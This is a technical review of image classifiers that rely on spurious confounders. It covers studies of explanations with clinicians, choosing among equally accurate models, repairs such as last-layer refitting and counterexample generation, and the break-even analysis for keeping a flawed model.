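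These results are probably close to the best case. To test whether people understood the explanations, Zhang and colleagues chose images on which the more accurate networks had more reasonable explanations. The best network was also almost 28 points more accurate than the worst, whereas models in a Rashomon set are about equally accurate. Participants in *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations* (2021) could tell a good text classifier from a poor one, but found the choice much harder when both models' explanations more or less matched human expectations.

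A bad explanation can leave people less able to predict a classifier's decisions than no explanation would. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes experiments in which 1,150 participants learned to predict a classifier's decisions. One classifier, which the researchers had deliberately biased, distinguished huskies from wolves. Participants who saw maps of visually striking regions that had nothing to do with the classifier predicted its decisions less well than those who saw no maps.

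### Studies with clinicians

Medical expertise does not reliably help people spot a biased model from its explanations. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a randomised trial in which 457 clinicians diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure. Without AI, their diagnoses were 73.0% accurate. Predictions from deliberately biased models lowered accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, or by 9.1 points when the clinicians also saw image explanations. The difference between these two drops could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2 points). Some explanations highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density, but the clinicians' accuracy still did not recover.

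Other studies used models without a planted bias and asked whether explanations improve diagnosis.

| Participants | Task | Accuracy with AI predictions | Accuracy with predictions and explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 76 dermatologists | melanoma | 79.9% | 82.7% |
| 35 neurosurgeons | brain MRI | 87.7% | 88.5% |

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* reports a statistically significant gain for the dermatologists, but 20 of the 76 did worse with explanations. The neurosurgeons' gain is not significant. An earlier melanoma study with 116 clinicians, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, found that explanations increased trust and confidence but did not significantly improve accuracy. The neurosurgeon study appears in a systematic review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*,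 which rated only eight studies (15.7%) at low risk of bias.

Experts can also reject a correct prediction because they disagree with its explanation. *A Concept-informed Interpretable Artificial Intelligence Framework for Breast Ultrasound Diagnosis* (2026) describes a tumour that the AI correctly called malignant. Seven of eight radiologists thought the AI's heat map highlighted the wrong region, and seven kept their original diagnosis of benign. The researchers picked out this single case as controversial, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

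All these studies measured how people diagnosed with a given model. Choosing a model is a different task, and a clinician could take more time over it and compare many cases. In *Exploring Radiologists' Expectations of Explainable Machine Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), senior radiologists named biased training data as a primary concern, but the survey does not show whether explanations can reveal it. *Mask of Truth* gives a reason for caution, because a model that detects glaucoma from eye photographs can focus on the correct region and still use the wrong feature.

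### Interfaces that show many models

*AI-Spectra* (Eerlings, Vanbrabant and colleagues, 2024) presents a dashboard that helps users compare dozens of models by drawing each one as a cartoon robot. The number of eyes shows how many hidden layers the network has, the colour of the antenna shows the mathematical function its units apply, and other details show how the developers altered its training images. For each new image, the dashboard stacks the robots above the classes their models predict, forming a bar chart. Users can see which prediction has the most support and what kinds of model disagree.

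They demonstrated the dashboard on handwritten digits. In one example, all the models recognised an ordinary 3 but disagreed when the researchers inverted its colours. A user could tell from the robots which models had been trained on many inverted digits, and give those models more weight. This works when the developers know which differences in training matter. If 30 networks differ only in their random seeds, the robots will look identical even if some networks rely on the background and others on the bird.

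The answer with the most votes can also mislead. Simplicity bias can lead most models in a collection to rely on the same confounder, such as the background, so a gull over land might get 25 votes for "landbird" and 5 for "waterbird". The user should then choose the minority answer, but can't tell this from the vote count.

Eerlings, Vanbrabant and colleagues tested their approach by training models and did not observe users. Luyten, Eerlings and colleagues warn in *Opportunities and Challenges of Model Multiplicity in Interactive Software Systems* that conflicting answers can confuse people and erode their trust. They also note that exploring a whole Rashomon set is daunting even for experts. The tool TimberTrek lets users explore many good decision trees, but it does not work for neural networks.

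There is some evidence that comparing models helps. *AI-Spectra* cites CueFlik, an older system in which people trained a model to re-rank web image search results. When CueFlik let users compare the current model with earlier versions and revert to one, they trained better models in the same amount of time. But these users could see each version's search results, which are much easier to judge than a model's internal reasoning.

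### Labelling images on which the models disagree

A practitioner can choose between candidate models without judging their explanations by collecting new images, finding those on which the models disagree, and asking an expert for the correct labels. The expert only has to recognise what is in the image, such as a gull, and doesn't need to understand attribution maps or prototypes. DivDis used 16 such labels to choose between its heads.

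Suppose a practitioner has ten models and collects images on which at least two of them disagree. Model A is right on 90% of these images and model B on 50%. If their errors are independent, A is right and B is wrong on 0.9 × 0.5 = 45% of the images, and B is right and A is wrong on 0.1 × 0.5 = 5%. On the remaining half, both are right or both are wrong, so labeling those images does not help separate A from B.

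The practitioner can label fewer images by using only those where A and B disagree and one of them is right. A is right on 90% of these images and B on the other 10%. The table shows how often the practitioner would choose A by picking the model with more correct answers and tossing a coin to break ties.

| Number of labels | Images on which any of the ten models disagree | Images on which only A or only B is right |
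|---|---|---|
| 3 | 86% | 97% |
| 5 | 92% | 99% |
| 10 | 98% | 99.9% |
| 16 | 99.6% | over 99.9% |

About ten labels are therefore enough in the first case and three to five in the second. With two classes, exactly one model is right whenever the two models disagree, so the practitioner can find the more useful images without any labels. With more classes, both models can be wrong when they disagree, so some labels will be wasted.

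The number of labels needed rises quickly when the models are more alike. If B were right on 80% of the images in the first column instead of 50%, the practitioner would need about 100 labels to choose A 98% of the time.

Labels don't always help people choose a sound model. If every gull in the available images is over water, the models may never disagree, and the practitioner has nothing to label. If all ten models rely on the background, labels will identify the most accurate one, but none of them is sound. For some medical images, a correct label requires a biopsy. Inspecting explanations can still help in these cases by suggesting which confounder to look for and which new images to collect.

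Feng and colleagues use disagreement in another way, by letting the system abstain when the models in their Rashomon slice disagree about an image. The practitioner then does not have to settle on one model for the difficult cases.

### Choosing after the fact

The more models a practitioner inspects, the more likely it is that one of them looks sound by luck. Suppose that a confounded model's attribution map happens to fall on the bird in half of all images. The chance that it does so in all five images that the practitioner inspects is 1 in 32, or about 3%. With 20 such models, the chance that at least one passes is

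1 − (31/32)²⁰ = 47%.

This calculation assumes that the maps vary independently, but models with the same confounder often have similar maps, which would lower the figure. The same calculation applies to labels if each model is right on half of the disputed images. A practitioner can guard against this kind of luck by testing the chosen model on five new images, which a confounded model would again pass only about 3% of the time.

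The new images should also break the link between confounder and label, for example by showing gulls on land. Another image of a gull over water can reveal that a good-looking map was a fluke, but it doesn't test whether the model would recognise a gull without the water.

People may also prefer a model because its explanation is pleasing. Kim and colleagues asked participants how much more accurate a model without explanations would have to be for them to choose it over one with explanations. The average answer was 6.2 percentage points for a low-risk task such as identifying birds, and 10.9 for a high-risk one such as driving. The same participants had struggled to use explanations to tell right from wrong predictions. *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026) found, in an experiment with 83 participants, that persuasive additions to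 an explanation, such as accuracy statistics, could win people over to a biased model.

A developer can exploit this. A lender with Black and colleagues' two credit-scoring models could show a regulator the one explained by income and tax payments and withhold the one explained by gender, without changing the outcome for any applicant in the data. Feng and colleagues' warning about cherry-picking also applies, since having many equally accurate models makes it easy to find one with a respectable explanation.

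Fixing the criteria before anyone sees the explanations makes self-deception and deliberate selection harder. When the confounder is known, Adebayo and colleagues recommend examining images that contain it and generating explanations for the class associated with it. A team could also set a numerical rule, such as rejecting any model that changes more than 5% of its predictions when the background changes. If the confounder is unknown, the team can still decide in advance how many models it will inspect, which images it will use, and who will judge them without knowing which model the developers prefer.

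Outsiders can check such a choice only if the developer also reports the other candidates. The report should include how many models the developer trained, how much difference in accuracy it allowed, and the results of the same tests for every model. The process behind *AI-Spectra* already stores each model's configuration, which would make this record easier to produce. In the credit example, a regulator with the full record would see that a model explained by gender makes the same decisions, and could ask whether income and tax payments are proxies for gender.

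## When does a flaw need a deeper repair than switching models?

A flaw needs a deeper repair when no last layer can separate the sound evidence from the confounder using the features the backbone already computes. This seems to be less common than one might expect. Bird classifiers, for example, usually learn about the bird as well as the background, so a new last layer can rely more on the bird if it is trained on images in which the background suggests the wrong class. When such images are scarce, creating more of them tends to help more than retraining the backbone on the same data, which often adds little.

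### Refitting the last layer on balanced images

Proto-RSet judges last layers by their loss on the skewed training images. Deep feature reweighting also keeps the backbone fixed, but fits the last layer to different images. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, describe the procedure as follows:

1. Train a network in the ordinary way on all the training images.
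2. Collect a smaller set in which every combination of label and confounder is equally common, for example as many gulls over land as over water.
3. Discard the old last layer and fit a new one to the balanced set by logistic regression.

The background doesn't predict the label in the balanced set, so giving it weight only causes errors. Kirichenko and colleagues drew ten random balanced sets from the validation images, fitted a last layer to each and averaged the weights. They also penalised the absolute size of the weights, which pushes the weights of irrelevant features to zero. The strength of this penalty is the only setting to tune. Once the features are stored, fitting a last layer to 1.2 million images takes minutes on one graphics card.

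The table compares the result with ordinary training and with Group DRO, a method that retrains the whole network to protect the worst group.

| Method | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.9% | 98.1% | 46.9% | 95.3% |
| Refitted last layer | 92.9% | 94.2% | 88.3% | 91.3% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 93.5% | 88.9% | 92.9% |

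The repair lowered average accuracy on Waterbirds by 3.9 points because that average reflects the skewed training mix, where the background is a useful clue. A Rashomon set defined by error rate on that mix, with a tolerance of three points, would therefore exclude the repaired classifier. Switching models would then fail even though the backbone is good enough. A practitioner could try computing Proto-RSet's ellipsoid from balanced images instead. Donnelly and colleagues did not test this, and a small balanced set might not be enough to determine thousands of prototype weights.

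### Does the backbone contain the sound features?

Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on versions of Waterbirds that varied the share of birds shown against their usual backgrounds. They then tested the networks on ordinary images and on images of the same kinds of birds against plain grey.

| Training images with the usual background | Worst group, ordinary backgrounds | Worst group, grey background |
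|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

The network trained without any unusual backgrounds did badly when backgrounds and birds conflicted, but it recognised birds on a grey background almost as well as the network trained on an even mix of backgrounds. So it had learned, or at least kept, what it needed to recognise the birds.

All of these networks started from weights pretrained on ImageNet, so their bird features may have come from that earlier training. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained small networks from scratch on images with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a harder picture in the bottom half. The bottom half determined the label, and the digit was the confounder. When the digit matched the label in every training image, the networks misclassified every image in the worst group. Refitting the last layer on balanced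 images still recovered high accuracy when the bottom half showed another digit or a piece of clothing, but not when it showed a car or truck. When the digit matched the label in only 99% of the training images, refitting came close to the best achievable accuracy even for cars and trucks.

Pretraining matters a lot for more realistic pictures. In *Deep Attention Reweighting*, Chew and Wang (2026) trained a smaller network on Waterbirds from scratch. Refitting its last layer raised accuracy on birds with unusual backgrounds only from 67.4% to 73.3%. Group DRO, which also updates the backbone, reached only 76.7% in the same comparison, so it didn't solve the problem either.

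Some flaws are also hard to fix by refitting only the last layer. Standard ImageNet networks tend to classify by texture rather than shape. When Kirichenko and colleagues tested a network on pictures in which the two conflict, it classified by shape 21.4% of the time. Refitting its last layer on images without the normal textures raised this to 34.0%, whereas training the whole network on such images gave 81.4%. The refit also lowered ordinary ImageNet accuracy from 76.0% to 65.1%. Someone who needs a classifier that relies mainly on shape would have to retrain the whole network.

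### When one feature responds to both bird and background

A refit can also fail if a single feature responds to both valid evidence and the confounder. Many networks compute a grid of values for each feature and average it before the last layer. Suppose one feature has a value of 10 wherever the backbone detects webbed feet or rippling water, and 0 elsewhere. If a photo of a gull on land shows webbed feet in one of 49 cells, and a photo of a warbler near a small pond shows rippling water in one of 49, the feature's average is 10/49, or about 0.2, in both. Any weight on this feature that helps the model recognise the gull as a waterbird also raises the warbler's waterbird score.

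Chew and Wang measured this mixing on pictures that combined a photograph of an object with a digit, the confounder. They replaced the object and then the digit with one from another picture, and recorded how much the network's output changed each time. The core effect percentage is the object's share of the total change, averaged over images. If replacing the object changes the output by 6 and replacing the digit changes it by 2, the percentage is 75%.

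| Network | Core effect percentage |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 69.9% |
| Last layer refitted on balanced images | 81.6% |
| Last layer and final convolutional layer refitted | 85.7% |
| Attention module and last layer fitted | 95.2% |
| Trained on data where the digit was uninformative | 95.6% |

The plain refit closed a little under half of the gap between ordinary training and the ideal network. Individual grid cells mostly responded to either the object or the digit, so averaging the cells caused much of the mixing. Chew and Wang therefore replaced the average with an attention module, which computes a weight for each cell from the features of the image. This is still editing because the backbone stays fixed. In the gull example, the module could give the cell with the feet a weight of 0.9 and the cell with the pond a weight close to zero, because other features differ between the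 two cells.

The module improved accuracy less than it improved the percentage. Across six datasets, it raised accuracy on images that break the usual pattern by 1.2 to 4.0 points compared with a plain refit. It had no advantage when the confounder was the colour of the digit to be recognised, because no choice of cells could separate colour from shape.

A ProtoPNet uses the highest similarity in the grid instead of an average, so this kind of mixing should affect it less. But Sacha and colleagues found that each cell also depends on its surroundings, so a prototype can still respond to both.

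The backbone may also detect the valid evidence in its early layers but lose it before the last layer. In *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) refitted a classifier on selected features from all layers and reported significant gains in worst-group accuracy on several standard benchmarks. This is worth trying before retraining, since it uses the same kind of balanced images.

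### Why removing the confounder from new images may not be enough

Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, provide the main evidence against simple repairs. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 photographs, some of which had a small box whose position revealed the class. They then trained the networks further on 2,500 images without boxes. The table shows accuracy on four kinds of test image when 60% of the original training images had boxes. For the last column, they kept the box but replaced the picture with one from another class, and counted an answer as correct if it matched the class indicated by the box.

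| Repair | No box | Box in the usual place | Box in a random place | Box kept, picture replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Further training of the whole network | 75.7% | 98.4% | 23.6% | 83.4% |
| Refitted last layer | 71.6% | 95.1% | 36.3% | 57.1% |
| Connectivity-based fine-tuning | 74.1% | 71.5% | 73.4% | 8.8% |

After further training of the whole network, its accuracy on pictures without boxes was respectable, but its predictions still followed the box in most pictures that had one. The refitted last layer also relied on the box, but less.

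These results seem to contradict those of Kirichenko and colleagues, but the repair images were different. In a balanced set the confounder is present and misleading half of the time, whereas Lubana and colleagues' clean images didn't contain it at all. An ordinary training step changes a last-layer weight in proportion to the average of

(p − y) · s,

where p is the predicted probability of the class, y is 1 for images of that class and 0 for others, and s is the value of the feature. If a feature responds only to boxes, s is zero in every clean image and the weight never changes. In a balanced set, images with a misleading box have a large s and a wrong prediction, so training reduces the weight. Fitting a new last layer from scratch avoids the problem for features that respond only to the box. But if a feature responds to both the box and the object, it gets a weight for the object, and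 the network continues to use the box through it. That may explain the middle row of the table.

Lubana and colleagues explain the failure of further training through the geometry of the loss. Take two trained networks with weights θ₁ and θ₂, and measure the loss along the straight line

θ(t) = (1 − t)θ₁ + tθ₂, for t from 0 to 1.

If the loss at some point exceeds the same weighted average of the losses at the two ends, there is a barrier between the networks. Lubana and colleagues call two networks mechanistically similar if the same changes to an image, such as moving the box, leave the loss of both unaffected. They conjecture that networks with a barrier between them are mechanistically different, even after allowing for units that can be swapped without changing the output. They show this for a simplified case with one hidden layer and support it with experiments on larger networks. Further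 training with a small or medium learning rate usually produced a network with no barrier between it and the original, and the two reacted to the box similarly.

Their own repair, connectivity-based fine-tuning, is designed to cross a barrier. Its loss has three parts. The first is the ordinary loss on clean images. The second keeps the loss on boxed images close to 1 at random points on the line between the old and new weights, which creates the barrier. The third pulls together the average features of boxed and clean images of the same class. The repair worked well on CIFAR-10, but on CIFAR-100, with boxes in 90% of the training images, the repaired network still followed the box in 46% of the pictures whose contents had been replaced. All the confounders in these experiments were artificial.

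The conjecture doesn't rule out repairs to the last layer. With fixed features, the loss is convex in the last-layer weights, so there can be no barrier between two last layers, even if one relies on a water prototype and the other on a wing. Lubana and colleagues mention linear models as an exception for a similar reason, because two linear models can use different evidence without a barrier between them.

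### Removing a direction from the internal features

If the confounder corresponds to a direction in the network's internal features, a practitioner can remove that direction. P-ClArC, one such method, first estimates it by taking images of a single class, such as gulls, and subtracting the average features of those without the confounder from the average features of those with it. Using a single class matters because otherwise the difference would also reflect the change from gulls to landbirds. If v is this direction, scaled to length 1, and z is the average of the features without the confounder, the method replaces the features h of every image with

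h′ = h − v vᵀ(h − z).

Suppose gulls over water have a value of 5 along v, and gulls over land average 1. The change sets every image's value along v to 1, so later layers can't use the difference.

The method also removes part of any useful feature that points partly along v. If the cosine similarity between the useful direction and v is c, the useful signal keeps √(1 − c²) of its strength, which is 80% at c = 0.6 but only 44% at c = 0.9. The projection applies to every class, so it can also harm accuracy on classes for which the background is legitimate evidence.

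*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* tested P-ClArC on networks trained with very few images that broke the pattern. The removal took seconds, and training the later layers took another minute or two. Finding the right layer was harder. The removal worked best right after the first convolutional layer for a simple confounder, background brightness, but at the fourth layer for one version of a face dataset and the sixth for another version. Removal that early means updating much of the backbone, which counts as retraining by the definition used here.

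A related method, RR-ClArC, leaves the features in place and penalises the network if its class scores change along v. It works like the gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues, but on internal features instead of pixels. Developers can limit it to certain classes, and it usually outperformed P-ClArC. However, developers must choose a penalty strength between 0.1 and 10 million, and small changes in the settings could alter the results drastically.

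Both methods need labels showing which images contain the confounder. The study also tested labels derived by clustering attribution maps. On a dataset where the confounder was a watermark's opacity, only 20% of the images assigned to one of the two rare groups belonged there. With these labels, RR-ClArC's average accuracy over the four groups fell from 68.7% to 57.0%, while P-ClArC's fell only from 65.9% to 64.6%.

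Model editing aims at even narrower changes, typically to one fact or one wrong prediction, as Lubana and colleagues describe it. A practitioner could in principle use the same idea to rewrite a rule such as "water means waterbird". Let W be a weight matrix in the network, k the features of a patch of water, and u a harmless output that should replace the current output Wk. The simplest edit is

W′ = W + (u − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk).

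For a patch with other features x, the edit changes the output by (u − Wk) × kᵀx / kᵀk. It has no effect on a patch whose features are orthogonal to k. But suppose the feature vector for a patch of wet feathers has the same length as k and a cosine similarity of 0.6 with it. That patch receives 60% of the correction. Narrow edits therefore have the same weakness as P-ClArC when valid evidence resembles the confounder. None of the comparisons below includes a narrow edit.

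### Retraining a ProtoPNet on user feedback

A deleted confounded prototype can come back when the network is retrained, because the water is still in the training images and still predicts the label. Bontempelli and colleagues point out this risk in an earlier tool that let users remove and replace prototypes. ProtoPDebug therefore adds a forgetting loss, which penalises prototypes that respond to things the user has rejected. Users can also mark good prototypes, and a second loss term encourages the network to keep them.

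Users give feedback on concepts rather than single images, so rejecting a patch of water once forbids it for the whole class. The earlier method IAIA-BL penalises prototypes that respond to irrelevant regions, which someone has to mark image by image. In Bontempelli and colleagues' experiments, feedback about concepts took less effort and was more effective.

According to Donnelly and colleagues, R3 goes further by using human feedback to learn a reward function that scores prototypes by what people want. Developers can turn the scores into loss terms for retraining or use them to guide the choice of replacement prototypes. This could save people from judging every new prototype, but a mistake in the reward function would affect all of them.

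Retraining can produce features that the old backbone lacked, which is the main reason to prefer these methods to Proto-RSet. But each round of feedback requires a training run and may still leave the confounder in use. The feedback also covers only what people can see in a prototype, so both methods would have missed the compression traces in Hoffmann and colleagues' experiment.

### Generating the missing images

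Another way to retrain is to change the data. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, use the flawed classifier to find which images the training data lacks. Their method, counterfactual knowledge distillation, starts with a training image and uses a generative model to make a small, realistic change that flips the classifier's prediction. A teacher, either a person or another model, then decides whether the true class has changed.

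If the generator turns the forest behind a warbler into a lake and the classifier switches to "waterbird", the teacher will still label the bird a landbird. The method then adds the new image to the training data with the label "landbird", which supplies the kind of image that was missing. If the generator instead changes the warbler into a gull, the classifier is right to switch, and in the version that Bender and colleagues tested, the teacher discards the image. The developer then trains the classifier on the enlarged dataset and can repeat the process.

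The teacher needs to recognise birds but doesn't need to know the confounder in advance. The teacher's answers also provide a measure of progress that doesn't depend on the skewed validation labels. This measure, which Bender and colleagues call feedback accuracy, is the share of generated changes that the teacher accepts as real changes of class.

Deep feature reweighting cannot work if a group is empty, because it has no examples from that group to balance against the others. Counterfactual knowledge distillation still worked in this situation on two datasets, one with artificial squares and one with watermarked faces. It is less clear that a generator trained only on gulls over water could produce a convincing image of a gull in a forest.

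The method depends heavily on the generator. On tissue images from two hospitals, where stain colour was the confounder, the generator that Bender and colleagues preferred raised average group accuracy (the mean accuracy across the four groups) from 55.3% to 78.7%. With three other generators, accuracy stayed the same or fell. The teacher also matters. When it answered at random, the classifier did no better than chance, so the gains did not come merely from having more images.

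In most of the experiments, the teacher was another network trained on data without the confounder. A developer with such data could use that network directly, so these experiments are useful mainly as a simulation of a human expert. People served as teachers only in a test with the artificial squares and a weaker confounder. They improved the classifier, but less than the network did. Reviewing four generated images for each of 1,000 originals would take an expert more than five and a half hours at five seconds per image.

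Developers can also change the data by keeping only some of their images. Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, tested this on ten datasets with known confounders. Choosing difficult images sometimes weakened the link between confounder and label, but this did not reliably make the classifier more robust.

### Balancing the groups during training

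Developers who have a confounder label for every training image can balance the groups while training the whole network. The simplest way is to discard images until all groups are equally large. On Waterbirds, where the smallest group has 56 images, this leaves 224 of the 4,795 training images. Reweighting keeps all the images but counts those from small groups more heavily. Group DRO, the method of Sagawa and colleagues, gives more weight during training to groups with a high loss.

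However, large networks can memorise a small group. Once the loss on the 56 waterbirds over land is close to zero, giving them extra weight changes little, even if the network fails on new waterbirds over land. Sagawa and colleagues counter this by strongly penalising large network weights and stopping training early. They can also add C/√n to the loss of a group with n images, where C is a constant. This addition is about eight times as large for the smallest group in Waterbirds as for the largest.

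Chew and Wang compared these three methods with a last-layer refit on six datasets, using networks trained from scratch. The refit beat all three on two datasets and trailed the best of them by 2 to 4 points on the other four. Kirichenko and colleagues cite later work in which features from ordinary training were highly competitive with those from Group DRO. Retraining with balanced groups therefore seems to offer only a modest advantage over a refit, and it requires far more labels.

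### The same flawed networks, repaired in five ways

The reproducibility study, published in April 2026, applied five repairs to the same flawed networks. Each dataset except the ovarian follicles had only 1,000 images, 800 of them for training. In the symmetric versions, 98% of each class had its usual value of the confounder, so each of the two rare groups had eight training images and two validation images. In the asymmetric versions, only one group was rare. The table shows average group accuracy in percent, with correct group labels given to the methods that need them.

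| Task and confounder | Before repair | Last-layer refit | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | Generated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square; background (symmetric) | 51.1 | 52.1 | 61.3 | 78.6 | 79.6 | 94.5 |
| Smiling; watermark (symmetric) | 51.3 | 57.5 | 56.3 | 65.9 | 68.7 | 79.6 |
| Blond hair; gender (symmetric) | 72.7 | 73.1 | 73.0 | 74.4 | 74.5 | 79.1 |
| Breast cancer; hospital (symmetric) | 55.3 | 63.2 | 72.6 | 72.1 | 81.3 | 78.7 |
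| Breast cancer; hospital (asymmetric) | 75.4 | 81.8 | 81.0 | 81.5 | 75.1 | 75.4 |
| Follicle stage; follicle size | 72.5 | 82.7 | 79.2 | 76.6 | 79.8 | 83.9 |
| Mean of all nine datasets | 64.7 | 68.8 | 71.3 | 75.2 | 78.9 | 84.1 |

Generating images gave the highest mean worst-group accuracy, about five points above the next best method, but raised it from 22% to only 63%. It did not help on the asymmetric cancer dataset, where three methods that need fewer resources gained about six points.

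In the first row, the original network relied almost entirely on the background, and the ordinary refit barely helped. The study suggests that the last layer may be the wrong place to separate such simple features, but training only that layer on the generated images raised accuracy to 94.5%, so the fixed backbone must have contained enough information about the square. Both repairs changed the same layer but used different images, so the main obstacle was the shortage of suitable images.

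The study also tested the refit under unfavourable conditions. On most datasets it used only 32 training images, which the networks usually classified perfectly already. Their loss was close to zero, so further training had little effect. Kirichenko and colleagues recommend using held-out images and training a new last layer, but the study continued training the old one. On the follicles, where the refit had 372 images and the network initially got 81.6% of them right, it gained ten points.

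These results do not independently confirm Bender and colleagues' paper, because Delzer and Bender, who wrote this study, also worked on that paper. The two publications also give identical scores for generated images, Group DRO and P-ClArC on all five datasets they share, but their scores for the last-layer refit differ. On the follicles, the refit reached 73.3% in the earlier paper and 82.7% in the later one, a bigger gap than that between many of the methods.

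Pretraining narrows the differences between repairs. Bender and colleagues also used UNI, a large network pretrained on tissue images, with its backbone fixed. On the cancer dataset, it scored 70.6% before any repair, 73.6% after a last-layer refit and 75.2% with generated images. The small network trained from scratch scored 55.3%, 71.9% and 78.7% at the same three stages.

### Matching the repair to the flaw

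A practitioner can test whether the backbone is the problem with fairly little effort, by fitting a new last layer to half of a balanced set of images and measuring worst-group accuracy on the other half. If that accuracy is high, the backbone is good enough, even if Proto-RSet could not remove the confounded prototype. If it is low, the next step is to try an attention module or features from earlier layers. Retraining makes sense if these also fail, or if the task requires something the backbone hardly represents, such as shape in the ImageNet example.

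With only a handful of images per group, a score may be low just because the new last layer had too little data to learn from. The practitioner should then collect or generate more images that break the link before moving to a new backbone, which would need those images too.

| Repair | Information needed | Cost | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refit the last layer | Balanced images, preferably held out | Minutes | Features that mix sound evidence with the confounder |
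| Add an attention module | Balanced images | Short training of a small module | Confounders on the object itself |
| Remove or penalise a direction | Confounder labels for some images | Minutes to hours, plus a search for settings | Damage to useful features |
| Rewrite one rule | An example and the output it should have | One change to a weight matrix | Side effects on similar features |
| Retrain a ProtoPNet on feedback | Judgements of prototypes | A training run per round | Confounders that prototypes don't show |
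| Generate counterexamples | A good generator and a reliable teacher | Highest computing cost in the 2026 comparison, plus hours of judging | Images that the generator can't produce |
| Balance groups in training | A confounder label for every training image | Full training, often for hundreds of passes | Memorised small groups |

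## When is it reasonable to keep a classifier with a known flaw?

Keeping a flawed classifier is reasonable if, on the images it will actually process, its mistakes do less harm than those of the best available alternative, and if someone keeps checking that this is true. The alternative may be an edited model, a retrained one or no model. In the University of Michigan's trial, for example, clinicians diagnosed patients more accurately without AI than with deliberately biased models.

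It can be reasonable to keep a flawed classifier when a search finds no equally accurate alternative, though a wider search might find one. Proto-RSet could not at first remove one prototype from the skin-lesion model, but it could after Donnelly and colleagues added candidate prototypes. A repair may also make the model worse on other images, usually the common ones where the confounder helps. In medicine, a changed model may need new tests and a regulator's approval, which takes time and money.

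The confounder may also still match the label wherever people use the model. The model then stays accurate but may be less useful than its accuracy suggests. For example, the skin-lesion classifier that relied on surgical ink will stay accurate as long as doctors keep marking suspicious lesions, but its answers only repeat the doctors' own suspicions.

### The break-even point

Suppose that a flawed model is right on 95% of the images where the confounder points to the correct class, and on 60% of the images where it doesn't. An edited model is right on 91% of both. If the confounder fails on a share q of all images, the flawed model's accuracy is

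0.95(1 − q) + 0.60q = 0.95 − 0.35q.

This is higher than 91% only if q is below 0.04/0.35, or about 11.4%. The flawed model's accuracy is 93.3% at q = 5% and falls to 88% at q = 20%.

The relevant q is its value where the classifier is used, which may differ greatly from its value in the test set. Estimates of q are also uncertain. If a practitioner checks 200 images from the clinic and the confounder fails on 10 of them, the estimate is 5%, but the 95% confidence interval is about 2% to 9%.

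The accuracy of 60% is harder to estimate because images that break the pattern are rare. If it was measured on 50 images, its standard error is about 7 percentage points. The true accuracy could easily be 46% or 74%, which would put the break-even point at 8% or 19%.

### Unequal costs and unequal groups

This calculation treats all errors alike. Suppose instead that an error costs c times as much when the confounder fails as when it holds. The flawed model is then the better choice only if

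q < 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.31c).

| Relative cost of an error when the confounder fails | Break-even point |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20.5% |
| 1 | 11.4% |
| 2 | 6.1% |
| 5 | 2.5% |
| 10 | 1.3% |

In medicine, c may well be large. A network that recognises a collapsed lung by the chest drain will tend to miss patients who have not yet been treated and so have no drain, and a correct answer matters most for these patients. With c = 5, the estimate of 5% from the clinic would favour the edited model, although the estimate's confidence interval just includes the break-even point.

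Errors can also fall mostly on one group of people. Suppose the confounder fails on 5% of images, all of them from a group that makes up a tenth of the patients. It then fails for half of that group.

| Patients | Errors of the flawed model | Errors of the edited model |
|---|---|---|
| The group (1,000) | 225 | 90 |
| Everyone else (9,000) | 450 | 810 |
| Total | 675 | 900 |

The flawed model makes 225 fewer errors than the edited model in total but 135 more in the group. Accuracy alone doesn't determine whether that is acceptable. If a hospital decides that no group may do worse than with the edited model, the 11.4% limit applies to the group's own images, and 11.4% of those is only 1.1% of all images.

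Sometimes the hospital can use both models. If the group consists of patients at a second clinic, for instance, the hospital could use the edited model there and the flawed model everywhere else, which would reduce the total to 540 errors.

### What happened at other hospitals

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a network on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the Clinical Center of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the NIH, so a network that recognised the hospital could predict the diagnosis fairly well. A separate network trained to recognise the hospital was right on more than 99.9% of the X-rays from each.

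The researchers measured performance by AUC, the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia higher than a randomly chosen one without. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Test images | AUC of the jointly trained network |
|---|---|
| Mount Sinai and NIH combined | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
| Indiana University's hospital network | 0.815 |

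The network did about as well in Indiana, where its AUC was 0.815, as it did within either of its own hospitals. Its AUC of 0.931 on those hospitals' combined images is misleading, because simply ranking patients by hospital, without looking at the X-rays, gave 0.861 on the same images. Telling the hospitals apart doesn't help a doctor at Mount Sinai, whose patients are all there. Keeping the network because of its 0.931 would therefore have been a mistake even at the hospitals that supplied the training data.

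Zech and colleagues also varied the share of pneumonia cases at each of the two hospitals while keeping the overall share at 5%. When the shares were equal, the network did about as well on X-rays from Indiana as on test images from the two hospitals. When one hospital had roughly ten times the other's share, the network did better on the two hospitals' test images but not on those from Indiana. Only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia, so those results are imprecise.

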